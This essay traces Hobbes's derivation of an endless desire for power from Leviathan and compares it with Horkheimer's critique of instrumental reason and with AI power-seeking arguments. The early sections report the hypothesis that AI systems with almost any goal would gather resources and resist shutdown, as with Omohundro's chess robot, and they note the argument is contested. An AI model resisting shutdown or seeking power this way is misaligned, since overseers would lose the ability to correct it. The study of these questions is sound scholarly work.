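# Hobbes's Desire of Power after Power in Critical Theory and in AI Power-Seeking Arguments

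## The question and the three bodies of writing it connects

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to every human being "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". By power he meant a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good, so money, friends and reputation count as power, as well as armies. He thought people keep acquiring more because they cannot otherwise secure what they already have, and not only out of greed.

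Two much later groups of writers have made claims that sound like this one. In the 1930s and 1940s the German philosopher Max Horkheimer described a society in which each member must look after themselves and reason had become only a tool for doing so. Since about 2008, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather power, whether or not its designers intended that. In each case the pursuit of means seems to go beyond what any particular end requires. Whether Hobbes is the common ancestor of the other two depends a good deal on what "ancestor" means.

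### Three settings

Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote his political works while the English state was falling apart. He left for Paris in 1640, spent the Civil War abroad and, according to Oakeshott's introduction to *Leviathan*, went home in 1652. *De Cive*, an earlier version of his political theory, appeared in 1642, the year the fighting began, and *Leviathan* in 1651. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes his aim as finding rational principles for a state that would not collapse from within. He concluded that almost any government is better than civil war and that people should therefore submit to an undivided and unlimited authority. The sentence about power is part of that project. By "manners" Hobbes meant the qualities of mankind that bear on living together in peace, and he was describing the people whom a government has to keep from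 fighting one another.

Horkheimer (1895–1973) was a junior manager in his father's textile business before he turned to philosophy. In 1930 he became professor of social philosophy at Frankfurt and director of the Institute for Social Research, which had opened there in 1924 with money inherited by Felix Weil, a student of politics with leftist aims. Also in 1930, he published *Beginnings of the Bourgeois Philosophy of History*, which has a chapter on Hobbes. (In this tradition, "bourgeois" refers to the property-owning class of modern capitalism and to the era it shaped.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* describes what followed. Soon after Hitler became chancellor in 1933, the Gestapo seized the Institute's building and Horkheimer lost his chair. He moved to Geneva and then, in 1934, to New York, where Columbia University gave the Institute a home. In 1941 he settled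 near Los Angeles, where he worked with the philosopher Theodor Adorno. He resumed his Frankfurt professorship in 1949.

Horkheimer's diagnosis changed during his exile. In early essays such as *Egoism and the Freedom Movement* (1936), he blamed suffering on an irrational organisation of society and supposed that a more rational one could relieve it. He called this outlook materialism at first and critical theory from 1937. By the 1940s he had come to suspect reason itself. His *End of Reason* came out in English in the Institute's journal, *Studies in Philosophy and Social Science*, in 1941. The same issue carried critiques of National Socialism that two of his colleagues had first given as lectures at Columbia. In the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno date the start of that book to 1942 and admit that the conditions of the time shaped its terms and the range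 of its questions. So Horkheimer, like Hobbes, wrote about self-preservation with a political catastrophe in view, though he had fled a strong state and Hobbes feared the lack of one.

The AI writing comes from a different milieu, computer science and analytic philosophy, and the catastrophe it concerns is hypothetical. Stephen Omohundro, of the firm Self-Aware Systems, posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in November 2007 and published it in February 2008. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone deliberately counteracts this tendency (Omohundro, 2008). In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) split the idea into two theses, and most later writers cite it in that form. The next part of this section states both theses.

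Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the concept of power has little explicit role in the founding papers by Omohundro and Bostrom. It became central in later work, such as the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) and the risk analysis of Joseph Carlsmith. The comparison with Hobbes therefore needs some care, since it is the later phrase "power-seeking" that brings him to mind. The power-seeking argument is also still in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines its leading defences and finds none strong enough to support a forecast of catastrophe.

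| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1642 | Civil war breaks out in England; Hobbes publishes *De Cive* |
| 1651 | Hobbes publishes *Leviathan* in English |
| 1668 | Hobbes's Latin revision of *Leviathan* appears |
| 1930 | Horkheimer becomes director of the Institute and publishes his book with the chapter on Hobbes |
| 1933–34 | The Institute goes into exile, by way of Geneva, in New York |
| 1936 | Horkheimer publishes "Egoism and the Freedom Movement" |
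| 1941 | Horkheimer publishes "The End of Reason" |
| 1944 | Horkheimer and Adorno circulate *Dialectic of Enlightenment* as a typescript |
| 1947 | *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* appear as books |
| 2007–08 | Omohundro posts, then publishes, "The Basic AI Drives" |
| 2012 | Bostrom publishes "The Superintelligent Will" |
| 2021 | Turner and colleagues publish their theorems on power-seeking; Carlsmith writes his risk analysis |
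| 2025–26 | Tarsney and Thorstad reassess the argument |

Horkheimer's first book on the subject appeared nearly three centuries after *Leviathan*, and Omohundro wrote sixty years after *Eclipse of Reason*. Over gaps this long, later writers could have received the idea through intermediaries or arrived at it independently.

### Ends, means and reason

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Money is a familiar example of an instrumental goal. A nurse saving for her daughter's schooling, a man who collects rare stamps and a nun who runs a hospice have very different final goals, but all three can use money. Somebody who knew nothing about them could still reasonably guess that they would welcome more of it.

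Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises that guess. It holds that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals help with nearly everything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also gives earning money as an example of how an agent might acquire resources. AI writers use "power-seeking" to mean efforts to gain or keep means that serve a wide range of goals. But an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it, and Thorstad illustrates this with money as well. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

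Convergence is paired with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant system could in principle want only to count grains of sand. If that is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will have decent aims, so the AI writers look to instrumental goals to predict what a machine with unknown aims would do.

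The shared vocabulary can mislead. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is the capacity relevant to his argument. He deliberately leaves aside richer senses of "rational", in which a person might count as irrational for wanting the wrong things. Horkheimer used "instrumental reason" for much the same capacity when people take it for the whole of reason, leaving reason no authority to judge ends. He thought this reduction was a historical disaster. In *Reason Against Itself* he describes reason's change from a power that perceives the meaning of things into "a mere instrumentality of self-preservation". In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) he calls the reduced kind subjective reason and contrasts it with an older, objective reason, by which people were supposed to judge what was worth wanting. Bostrom and Horkheimer therefore describe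 much the same capacity but differ on whether it is, or should be, all there is to reason. The word "instrumental" in both "instrumental convergence" and "instrumental reason" proves little about how the ideas are related, because the first is a claim about goals and the second is a conception of reason.

"Self-preservation" is even harder to pin down, because it has a different role in each of the three literatures. In Hobbes it is a strong desire that most people have, and also a right, in the absence of government, to do whatever one sincerely judges necessary to stay alive. For Horkheimer it is the only end left once people no longer use reason to judge ends, and it becomes rather hollow, since people who live only to preserve themselves lose hold of what they are preserving. In the AI argument it can be just a means to some other end. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example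 of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot would resist being turned off, but only because it could then play no more games.

The word "drive" causes similar trouble. Omohundro uses it for tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Horkheimer took the idea of inner drives from Sigmund Freud, who meant forces in the psyche that a person may repress, with some harm to themselves. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Hobbes's own word is "desire", and it is a question about his text whether he means something more like a felt urge, such as hunger, or more like an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return.

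### Three meanings of "common ancestor"

"Common ancestor" is a term from biology, where resemblance does not prove shared descent. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens that projects an image onto a retina, but the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had no such eye, and the two lineages evolved it separately. Arguments can likewise be similar because of descent or because they respond to similar problems. Someone who calls Hobbes the common ancestor of Horkheimer's critique and the AI argument could be making any of three claims.

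The later writers may have read Hobbes and used him, which this report calls direct use. The evidence for it would be quotations, citations, lecture notes, letters, or a turn of phrase too peculiar to be a coincidence. Bostrom, for example, credits Omohundro in a footnote with two pioneering papers, and adds that his own treatment differs in substantial ways although the underlying idea is the same. A comparable note about Hobbes would be strong evidence, but a citation alone would not, since authors also cite Hobbes to attack him, to illustrate a point they reached by other means, or to sound authoritative. A stronger sign is that the later argument would lack a step without him. Failure to mention Hobbes is weaker evidence against direct use, because nobody lists everything they have read, though it counts for more when a writer is otherwise careful to name debts.

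Hobbes's argument might also have reached them through intermediaries, without their reading *Leviathan*. To establish this, a historian has to document who read whom at every link, and show that the argument itself was passed on each time, not just a word like "self-preservation" or a dim view of human nature. If one link is missing, the history is a conjecture. Omohundro's case shows how much work this takes. His talk relies on the economists' theory of expected utility, which he traces to John von Neumann, and according to which an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some measure of value is open to exploitation. To connect that theory to Hobbes, a historian would have to show that its makers, or the people they learned from, took something from him, and that what they took included the step from insecurity to endless acquisition. With Horkheimer, the difficulty is that there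 are too many possible sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Schopenhauer, Marx and Freud among the thinkers who formed him, so a passage of his that sounds like Hobbes may owe its content to one of them. A looser version of the transmission claim, on which everyone who has written about self-interest since 1651 is Hobbes's heir, is not worth testing because no evidence could count against it.

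The remaining possibility is that the arguments share only their premises and conclusion. When each author wrote and what they read have no bearing on this. We can test it by writing out each argument step by step, with the terms defined, and checking whether the steps match. It also helps to remove a premise. For example, if we assume that an agent has no rivals, and the conclusion that it should gather ever more power fails in one author's argument but holds in another's, then the two authors reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. Strictly speaking, arguments that share only premises and a conclusion have no common ancestor, though people sometimes use the phrase for them.

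These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. A scholar may know *Leviathan* well and take from it something other than the argument about power, and two writers who have never heard of each other may make the same argument from the same premises.

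## How Hobbes derives the endless desire for power

Hobbes did not set out his argument step by step, and its pieces lie in three chapters of *Leviathan*. In chapter 6, *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he explained what he meant by good and by felicity, his word for happiness. He defined power in chapter 10, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*. The conclusion comes in chapter 11, where, in the Standard Ebooks text, he "put" the desire for power as a general inclination of all mankind. That sounds more like laying down a claim than proving one. But he went straight on to give its cause, and from the cause and the definitions together we can reconstruct an argument:

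1. Good, for any person, is whatever that person desires (chapter 6).
2. No good brings desire to rest. As long as people live, they go on wanting things (chapters 6 and 11).
3. Felicity is therefore continual success, as desire moves from one object to the next (chapters 6 and 11).
4. People want to assure "the way of [their] future desire", and not only to enjoy a thing once (chapter 11).
5. Power is a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good (chapter 10).
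6. People therefore want to have power and to keep it.
7. Nobody can make their present power secure without acquiring more (chapter 11).
8. People generally seek what they see to be necessary for what they want (Hobbes leaves this unstated here).
9. They therefore seek more power, and because the new power needs securing in its turn, they go on seeking it until they die (chapter 11).

The unstated premise, that people take whatever steps they think their chief ends require, is fairly easy to accept with some allowance for laziness and error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar premise to Hobbes, that people *ought* to take those steps. But a conclusion about what people are inclined to do requires a premise about what they actually do. The argument depends mostly on the claim that present power is insecure without more, and on the step from "more" to "more without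 end".

### Why desire has no resting place

Hobbes thought that desires are small motions inside the body, which he called endeavours, that come before any visible action. An endeavour towards something is a desire, and an endeavour away from something is an aversion. People call the objects of their desires "good" and the objects of their aversions "evil", so for Hobbes nothing is good in itself. He also thought that because a person's body is always changing, the same things cannot always arouse the same desires in it.

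Hobbes denied that this life contains the highest good, or *summum bonum*, of older moral philosophers, which would leave anyone who reached it with nothing further to want. He set aside the happiness of heaven, as something the living cannot comprehend. He thought a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses and imagination had stopped. In his view, someone who gets what they want is already on the way to the next thing, and nobody has lasting tranquillity, because life is never without desire or fear.

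According to the article *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* (2023), the prevailing interpretation is that Hobbes treats happiness as an individual project that the state merely makes possible. The article argues against this. Hobbes distinguished human beings from other animals partly by their curiosity, and he regarded people who live only for bodily pleasure as dull, which suggests that he thought some lives objectively better than others. If that is right, the first premise needs qualifying, but the argument about power can survive, because it requires only that people expect to have further desires and care now about satisfying them. The argument is harder to reconcile with another remark the article quotes, in which Hobbes wrote that sensual pleasures please only for the present and make people less ambitious. People who pursue such pleasures would care little about satisfying their future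 desires, so the "general inclination" must be weaker in some people than in others.

Insecurity can give even a person with a single settled aim a motive to gather means, so this motive does not depend on Hobbes's denial of a highest good. Suppose a woman would be content to play the lute every evening for the rest of her life. She still needs strings, a roof and free evenings, and if she could lose any of these, she has reason to build up reserves. The denial of a highest good adds that aims keep changing, so there is always some further desire for the means to serve. Since people don't know quite what they will want in ten years, the best means to hold are those that suit many purposes. Hobbes did not state this last inference explicitly, but it fits his phrase, since he wrote of assuring the *way* of future desire rather than any particular object.

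### What counts as power, and why it grows

The word "apparent" in the definition of power comes from Hobbes's account of deliberation. An action starts a long chain of consequences, and hardly anyone can see to the end of it. If the good consequences a person can foresee outweigh the evil ones, the whole chain is an apparent good. Hobbes's argument therefore holds even if people accumulate the means to something that will disappoint them.

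Hobbes divided power into original and instrumental. Original power, which he also called natural, is an exceptional quality of body or mind, such as strength, good looks, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental power, such as riches, reputation or friends, is what people acquire through those qualities or by luck and can use to acquire more power. All power in Hobbes's sense is a means to something, but he used "instrumental" only for means that help people get further means, which is narrower than its sense in "instrumental goal".

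Hobbes thought that power increases "as it proceeds", like fame, or like a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes. His examples show how the power a man already has might make it easier to gain more. A rich man who gives freely acquires friends and servants, whose strength adds to his own. People who need protection attach themselves to a man with a reputation for power, and their support helps to give him the power he was reputed to have. Success makes a man look wise or lucky, and others then fear him or rely on him.

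Chapter 10 also gives examples of how people can lose power. Riches without generosity attract envy and make their owner prey to others. Hobbes defined a man's worth as the price others would give for the use of his power, so it depends on what they need and how they judge him. A good general is worth much more in war than in peace, even if his skill is unchanged. The sciences are only a small power, because only people who have already learned a good deal of science can recognise them. Much of what Hobbes counted as power therefore consists in other people's needs and opinions, and its holder cannot store it.

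### The person content with moderate power

Hobbes argued that people keep seeking power because they cannot secure the power and means to live well that they already have "without the acquisition of more". This cause applies even to people who are content with moderate power and do not hope for a more intense delight than they have yet had. He allowed that such hope or discontent is sometimes the cause, since he wrote only that this is "not always" so.

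A merchant who would be happy with his current income for the rest of his life may still buy a share in a second ship, because his only ship could sink and he wants to protect that income. To an observer, he looks just like a greedy neighbour who does the same. This makes the argument more interesting than a complaint about greed. Moralists could tell the neighbour to want less, but that advice doesn't apply to the merchant, who only wants to keep what he has.

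The merchant example also helps settle whether Hobbes's "desire" of power is a felt urge, like hunger, or more like an instrumental goal. According to chapter 6, every desire is a bodily motion with some delight attached, so the desire for power is at least that. But the merchant's desire arises from a judgement about means. He would stop wanting the second ship if he came to believe that the first could not sink, whereas a change of belief would not end his hunger.

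In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes illustrates this desire with kings, who have the greatest power and still try to assure it, at home by laws and abroad by wars. The example supports him, since it suggests that even the most powerful people remain insecure. But the end of the sentence seems to weaken that support. Hobbes wrote that once a king has assured his power, a new desire follows, in some kings for fame from conquest, in others for ease and sensual pleasure, and in others for admiration of their skill in some art. If a king can finish securing his power, then only desire in general is endless, and a king who has turned to pleasure is not obviously still seeking power after power. This is in tension with chapter 13, where Hobbes wrote that sovereigns stand at all times like gladiators with their weapons pointing at one another, so they never finish securing their power abroad.

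### Whether the argument needs the fear of death

Many accounts of Hobbes treat self-preservation as the basis of everything else in his philosophy. According to *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness*, Leo Strauss thought that for Hobbes the good is life itself, and the state is good because it is the most effective way to prevent violent death. Hobbes's writing offers plenty of support for this reading, but most of it comes from an argument other than his derivation of the endless desire for power.

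In the first chapter of *De Cive*, Hobbes treated self-preservation as a basic drive. He wrote that everyone shuns death, the chief of natural evils, by an impulse of nature no weaker than the one by which a stone moves downward. Protecting one's own life is therefore not contrary to reason, he argued, and everyone has a right to do it. That right would be useless without a right to the necessary means. Each person must judge which means are necessary, because people are equal by nature and nobody has a better claim to judge for them. Since a person might judge almost anything to be necessary, everyone has a right to everything. This conclusion concerns what people may do without a government and leaves open whether they will want power without end. In the same chapter, Hobbes suggested that fear restrains the appetite for power, writing that without fear people would pursue dominion over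 others more greedily than society with them.

*De Cive* has no counterpart to *Leviathan*'s chapters on the passions (chapter 6) and power (chapter 10). Deborah Baumgold's *Three-Text Edition of Thomas Hobbes's Political Theory* (2017), which matches *Leviathan* passage by passage with the two earlier versions of the theory, shows counterparts to both chapters in *The Elements of Law*, which Hobbes circulated in manuscript in 1640. Chapter 13, on the state of war, has counterparts in both earlier works. Hobbes was evidently able to publish the argument from self-preservation to war without his account of felicity and power. This suggests, but does not establish, that the argument doesn't depend on that account, because he planned *De Cive* as part of a trilogy and left human nature to another volume, *De Homine*.

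Self-preservation has more than one role in *Leviathan*. In chapter 13 it is people's main aim when they become enemies, though Hobbes allowed that they sometimes fight for delight alone. In chapter 14 it is the basis of both a right and a rule of reason, which forbids people to do what destroys their lives or takes away the means of preserving them. Hobbes also extended the idea slightly beyond survival. He wrote that when people give up rights, they do so for the security of their lives and of the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it".

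Hobbes's argument in chapter 11 does not depend on an aversion to death. He mentions death in the famous sentence only as the point at which the desire for power stops. People there want to secure a contented life and the means to live well, and the lute player could want those without dreading death. She does have to be alive to play, so she, like anyone who cares about their later desires, has a reason to preserve herself. But self-preservation is here a means to other goals, and a conclusion of the argument rather than a premise. Hobbes also recognised that people can desire something beyond their own lives. They want fame after death, knowing that they will not be there to feel it, because they enjoy imagining it now.

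A respectable objection to separating the two arguments in this way is that self-preservation underlies every desire, including the desire for power. Hobbes suggested in chapter 6 that pleasure helps what he called vital motion, such as the pulse, breathing and digestion. The 2023 article describes the underlying mechanism, *conatus* (Latin for endeavour), as one that makes every creature desire what preserves it and avoid what threatens it. But even if self-preservation causes people's wants on that reading, they may still want other things more than life. Hobbes knew that men risk death in duels because of a few rash words and the fear of dishonour. An argument that starts from what people want can take those wants as given, whatever produced them.

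### A store of food

A simple calculation shows how much insecurity alone can contribute to the desire for power. Suppose a household lives on a store of food, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that damp, fire or rats will destroy it. The chance that the store lasts 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

Now the household has a second store in a different place, and losing one store does not make losing the other more likely. If only one store survives the year, the household can use it to replace the other before the next year begins. It therefore runs out only if it loses both in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance of lasting 20 years is 0.99²⁰, about 82 per cent. With three stores, it is 0.999²⁰, about 98 per cent. With *n* stores over *T* years, the chance is (1 − 0.1ⁿ)ᵀ, which rises with every added store but never reaches 1.

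| Stores | Chance of lasting 20 years | Gain from the last store added | Chance if stores also attract raiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | – | 10% |
| 2 | 82% | 70 points | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 16 points | 53% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.8 points | 44% |

This household is not greedy, since it eats no more with three stores than with one. The example also doesn't depend on the fear of starving, since the numbers would be the same if the household stored lute strings instead of food. So Hobbes was right that a person with moderate desires can have good reason to want more than they have.

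But this reason weakens quickly. The second store adds 70 percentage points of safety and the fourth adds less than two, though each presumably takes about as much work to build and guard. If the household builds a new store only when it adds at least one point, it will stop at four, because a fifth would add less than 0.2 points. The last column of the table includes a danger Hobbes himself raises, that riches expose their owner as a prey, on the assumption that each store held adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that raiders carry off everything. A second store is then still well worth having, but a third makes the household slightly less safe.

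### What would make the desire endless

Hobbes's conclusion can be defended by reading "power after power" as the repeated replacement of lost power. A household with two stores loses exactly one of them in 18 per cent of years, so it has to fill another about every five or six years for as long as it lasts. Its desire for power is perpetual in this sense, though it never holds more than two stores. Hobbes may have partly meant this. But he wrote of acquiring "more", and a falling body that gathers speed is an odd image for replacing a loss, so he probably had growth in mind as well.

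The best support in the text for endless growth is Hobbes's claim that people want to assure "forever" the way of their future desire. Any fixed number of stores will eventually fail. Three stores have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and the chance falls towards zero as the period lengthens. To have a real prospect of never running out, the household must keep building, so its desire for more is endless. If it holds one store in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, the chance that it never runs out is about 89 per cent. But people die, and for someone with 50 years to live, four stores are enough to give a 99.5 per cent chance. A concern with "forever" makes sense only if they also care about their descendants or something else that outlasts them.

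Another possibility is that what people want to secure keeps growing. So far the household has wanted to secure only one store's worth of food, with the other stores as a buffer. Suppose instead that it comes to regard everything it owns as part of living well. Each gain then adds to what it must protect, and the old buffer is no longer big enough. Hobbes's wording permits this, because the power that a man "hath present" grows whenever he adds to it. His account of felicity even makes it likely, since attaining one object only opens the way to another. But the argument was interesting because it concerned people who would be content with a moderate power, and someone whose standard of living well keeps rising is no longer quite such a person.

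Diminishing returns would also fail to stop anyone who ranked security above everything else, since they would sacrifice anything else for even a tiny gain in it. Hobbes did not think people were like that, and he remarked in chapter 11 that the love of ease leads men to abandon the protection they might hope for from their own labour. Power might also become easier to gain as it accumulates, as Hobbes supposed, so that the effort of adding to it shrinks along with the benefit. Whether people ever stop would then depend on which shrinks faster, and Hobbes does not show in these chapters that it is always the effort. Or the danger itself may grow because other people are adding to their power too, though interpreters dispute whether rivalry, love of glory or the habits of a market society mainly explains the endless pursuit of power in Hobbes. Any of these additions might be true of some people,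 but each goes beyond the insecurity of present means, which by itself supports holding a reserve and then stopping.

### What the sovereign changes and what he leaves in place

Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign, who may be one man or an assembly. At the start of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, the members of a multitude covenant, each with every other, to treat the sovereign's actions and judgements as their own. They do this without first becoming better people, since chapter 17 describes those who set up a commonwealth as naturally loving liberty for themselves and dominion over others. The remedy also unites power instead of removing it. In chapter 10, Hobbes says that the greatest human power is one that unites the powers of most men in a single person, and he gives a commonwealth as an example.

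The sovereign first makes it safe to rely on promises. According to chapter 14, without a common power any reasonable suspicion makes a covenant void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. Two households, for example, could not safely agree to guard each other's stores. Once somebody can compel both of them to keep their word, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the agreement binds. Work also becomes worthwhile again. In the condition of war there is no place for industry, because its fruit is uncertain.

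In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes gave the sovereign other duties that directly affect what a household has. The sovereign must have people taught not to take one another's goods by violence or fraud, and must administer justice equally to rich and poor. The laws should provide for people who cannot work because of some accident, so that they do not depend on private charity.

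Suppose that good government cuts the yearly chance of losing a store from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A single store then has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, the same chance the household used to get from two. A second store would still raise the chance to 99.8 per cent, so the household has some reason to want more, but much less than before. People of moderate desires gain most, because they can now safely be moderate. Hobbes thought that love of ease disposes people to obey a common power, and that love of knowledge does too, because it needs leisure and therefore someone else's protection.

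The sovereign does not end desire, and Hobbes did not require him to. Hobbes took the safety of the people to include, besides bare preservation, all the other contentments that each person can acquire by lawful industry without danger to the commonwealth. He compared laws to hedges planted to keep travellers on the road, not to stop them. Subjects may still pursue riches, office and admiration, one after another, by means that do not hurt the commonwealth, and they still have no highest good in which their desire could rest. *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* quotes Arnaud Milanese as saying that the commonwealth does not make felicity, since felicity is bound up with the power that we ourselves increase.

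Some insecurity also remains. Hobbes reminded his readers that they lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, although they know there are laws and armed officers to enforce them. Every subject also keeps the right to resist anyone who comes to kill him, including the sovereign's own officers, because no one can be understood to have given that right away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a serious difficulty. If the duty to obey lapses when protection fails, and each subject may judge whether it has failed, then perhaps people never really left the state of nature. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism".

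Sovereigns themselves get no relief, because no common power stands over them. They therefore keep forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and send spies among their neighbours. Hobbes thought this tolerable because it protects their subjects' industry and does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

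## Whether uncertainty, rivals, glory or market society drives the desire

Hobbes thought that the desire for power stops only at death, but the insecurity of present means gives people a good reason to keep a reserve and then stop. Interpreters disagree about why the desire continues. Some hold that an uncertain future is enough to explain it. Others point to the threat from rivals, the pleasure of being ahead, or the market society that was developing around Hobbes. How widely his conclusion applies depends on which explanation is right, because almost any agent faces an uncertain future, but only some societies have a labour market.

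### An uncertain future

In the single-agent version of the argument, an uncertain future gives an agent reason to gather more power whether or not anyone else wants what it has. The sentence in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* about the cause of the desire fits this version, since it mentions no rivals. The best further support is in chapter 12, on religion, where Hobbes compared the prudent man to Prometheus, who was bound to a mountain while an eagle ate by day whatever part of his liver had grown back overnight. A man who looks too far ahead has his heart gnawed all day by fear of "death, poverty, or other calamity", and rests only in sleep. Hobbes explained this fear by saying that people know good and bad fortune have causes but cannot see most of them. They can therefore never be sure they have done enough.

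But this passage is about endless anxiety, which is different from endless acquisition. The anxious people in chapter 12 imagine invisible powers and try to please them, rather than building a bigger store, and in chapter 11 anxiety about the future leads people to study causes. Hobbes also thought the comparison fitted the "over-provident" best, which suggests that they worried more than was sensible. Anxiety may well explain why a household with four stores of food wants a fifth, but it doesn't give the household a good reason to build one.

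The single-agent version also leaves out most of what Hobbes counted as power. A castaway would be wise to store food, but he would have no friends, servants or reputation. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that in *Leviathan* all power depends on other people, because even the ablest person needs them at least not to interfere. So although the single-agent version follows from Hobbes's premises, it is unlikely to be all he meant.

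### Rivals

In the competitive version, an agent must gather more power because rivals may do so. Hobbes came closest to building this into the idea of power itself in *The Elements of Law*, where he wrote that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so only "the excess of the power of one above that of another" counts. Power in this sense is positional, so one party's gain is another's loss. Field gives the example of two people racing for an apple, where the slower runner's speed gets him nothing. If all power works like this, anyone whose rivals gain power must gain more just to keep what they have.

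Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* reaches a similar conclusion from distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence. People are roughly equal, he argued, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. People with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must therefore expect others to join forces and take it. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was "anticipation", mastering as many others as possible by force or trickery until no one left was powerful enough to be dangerous.

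Hobbes argued that even people with moderate desires have to seek more power. Some people, he wrote, enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would gladly stay "within modest bounds", but they could not survive for long by defence alone. A few conquerors are enough to produce this effect. If one person in ten is a conqueror and nobody can tell which, someone with ten neighbours has about a 65 per cent chance of living near at least one.

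Anticipation ends when no rival is left who could do any harm. Hobbes assumes people are equal enough that the weak can always plot or combine against the strong, so no one reaches that point. An agent that no combination of others could hurt would have no reason to seek more power in anticipation of attack.

In a simple model of this competition, two parties have 10 units of power each, and each party's chance of winning a conflict is its share of the total, so each has a 50 per cent chance. If one doubles its power to 20 units, its chance rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent. If the rival then doubles too, both are back at 50 per cent, with twice the power and no more safety. The table shows what one party can expect on average if the winner gets something worth 100 and the ten extra units cost 10.

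| | Rival stays at 10 units | Rival doubles to 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 units | 50 | 33 |
| Double to 20 units | 57 | 40 |

Doubling is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 57 beats 50 and 40 beats 33. But the rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which David Gauthier used in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) to model Hobbes's state of nature. Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986) divides the population into dominators, who want conquest for its own sake, and moderates, who want power over others only for protection. Moderates have to fear the dominators, and also one another, because a frightened moderate may strike first.

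Jean Hampton raised a difficulty for such models in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). People who expect to deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to hold back. If the two parties in the table face the same choice every year, and the rival answers one doubling by doubling in every later year, then whoever starts gains 7 once and loses 10 every year after. Hampton concluded that short-sightedness must be part of Hobbes's explanation. That is a little hard to reconcile with Prometheus, who looks too far ahead, though different people may make opposite mistakes. Hobbes can also reply that a party whose rival conquers it this year may not get another turn.

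The race in the model ends if the parties weigh what they gain from more power against what they give up to get it. The larger the totals, the less one more unit adds to a party's share. When both have 25 units, another would raise the chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about as much as they would give up for it, so they stop. But they never have enough power to be secure, unlike the household that stored food. Four stores made the household nearly certain of lasting 20 years, while these rivals have the same 50 per cent chance at 25 units as they had at 10. If their lives were at stake, and they would give up anything for a slightly better chance, nothing in the model would stop them.

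The model also assumes that a defender has no advantage over an attacker. If an attacker needed more than twice the defender's power to win, two parties with 10 units each would both be safe, and neither would have to start. Hobbes denied that moderate people could rely on defence, but his only real argument for this in chapter 13 is that attackers can join forces, which defenders can also do. In chapter 11 he wrote that fear of oppression leads a man either to strike first or "to seek aid by society".

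The order of chapter 11 is another difficulty for the competitive version. Hobbes mentions competition only in the paragraph after the one on "power after power", where the desire for riches, honour and command leads to conflict. He seems to explain competition there by the desire for power, whereas the competitive version needs competition to explain the desire. On the other hand, his example of people who cannot rest secure is kings, who need protection from other people.

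### Whether Hobbes changed his idea of power

The definition of power in *Leviathan* refers only to means and ends, not to other people. Power is therefore not positional by definition, and the competitive version needs an argument. Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, points out that nothing in the definition requires one person's gain to be another's loss. Two farmers can both have a better harvest. Read thinks that people in the state of nature are set against each other mostly by a lack of trust. Peace would make both sides safer, but neither can count on the other to lay down its arms.

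Field argues that Hobbes's idea of power changed between the two books. In the *Elements*, a man's power was basically his natural faculties, such as strength and knowledge, and riches were honourable only as signs of the power that had acquired them. Even there, she doubts that "power" simply meant superiority, because Hobbes still described people as equal in power, and if power were only superiority, equals would have none. A man's power was still his own, though what he could achieve with it depended on how it compared with other people's.

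According to Field, power in *Leviathan* is whatever is effective in getting people what they want, and the allegiance of others is most effective. The *Elements* describes equal powers destroying one another, but the matching passage in *Leviathan* describes friends and servants as "strengths united" and power as growing as it proceeds. The slower runner may still get the apple if he has friends to block his opponent or enough money to buy it. Lechner, in *On Silviya Lechner*, also finds a change from a relative to an instrumental notion of power.

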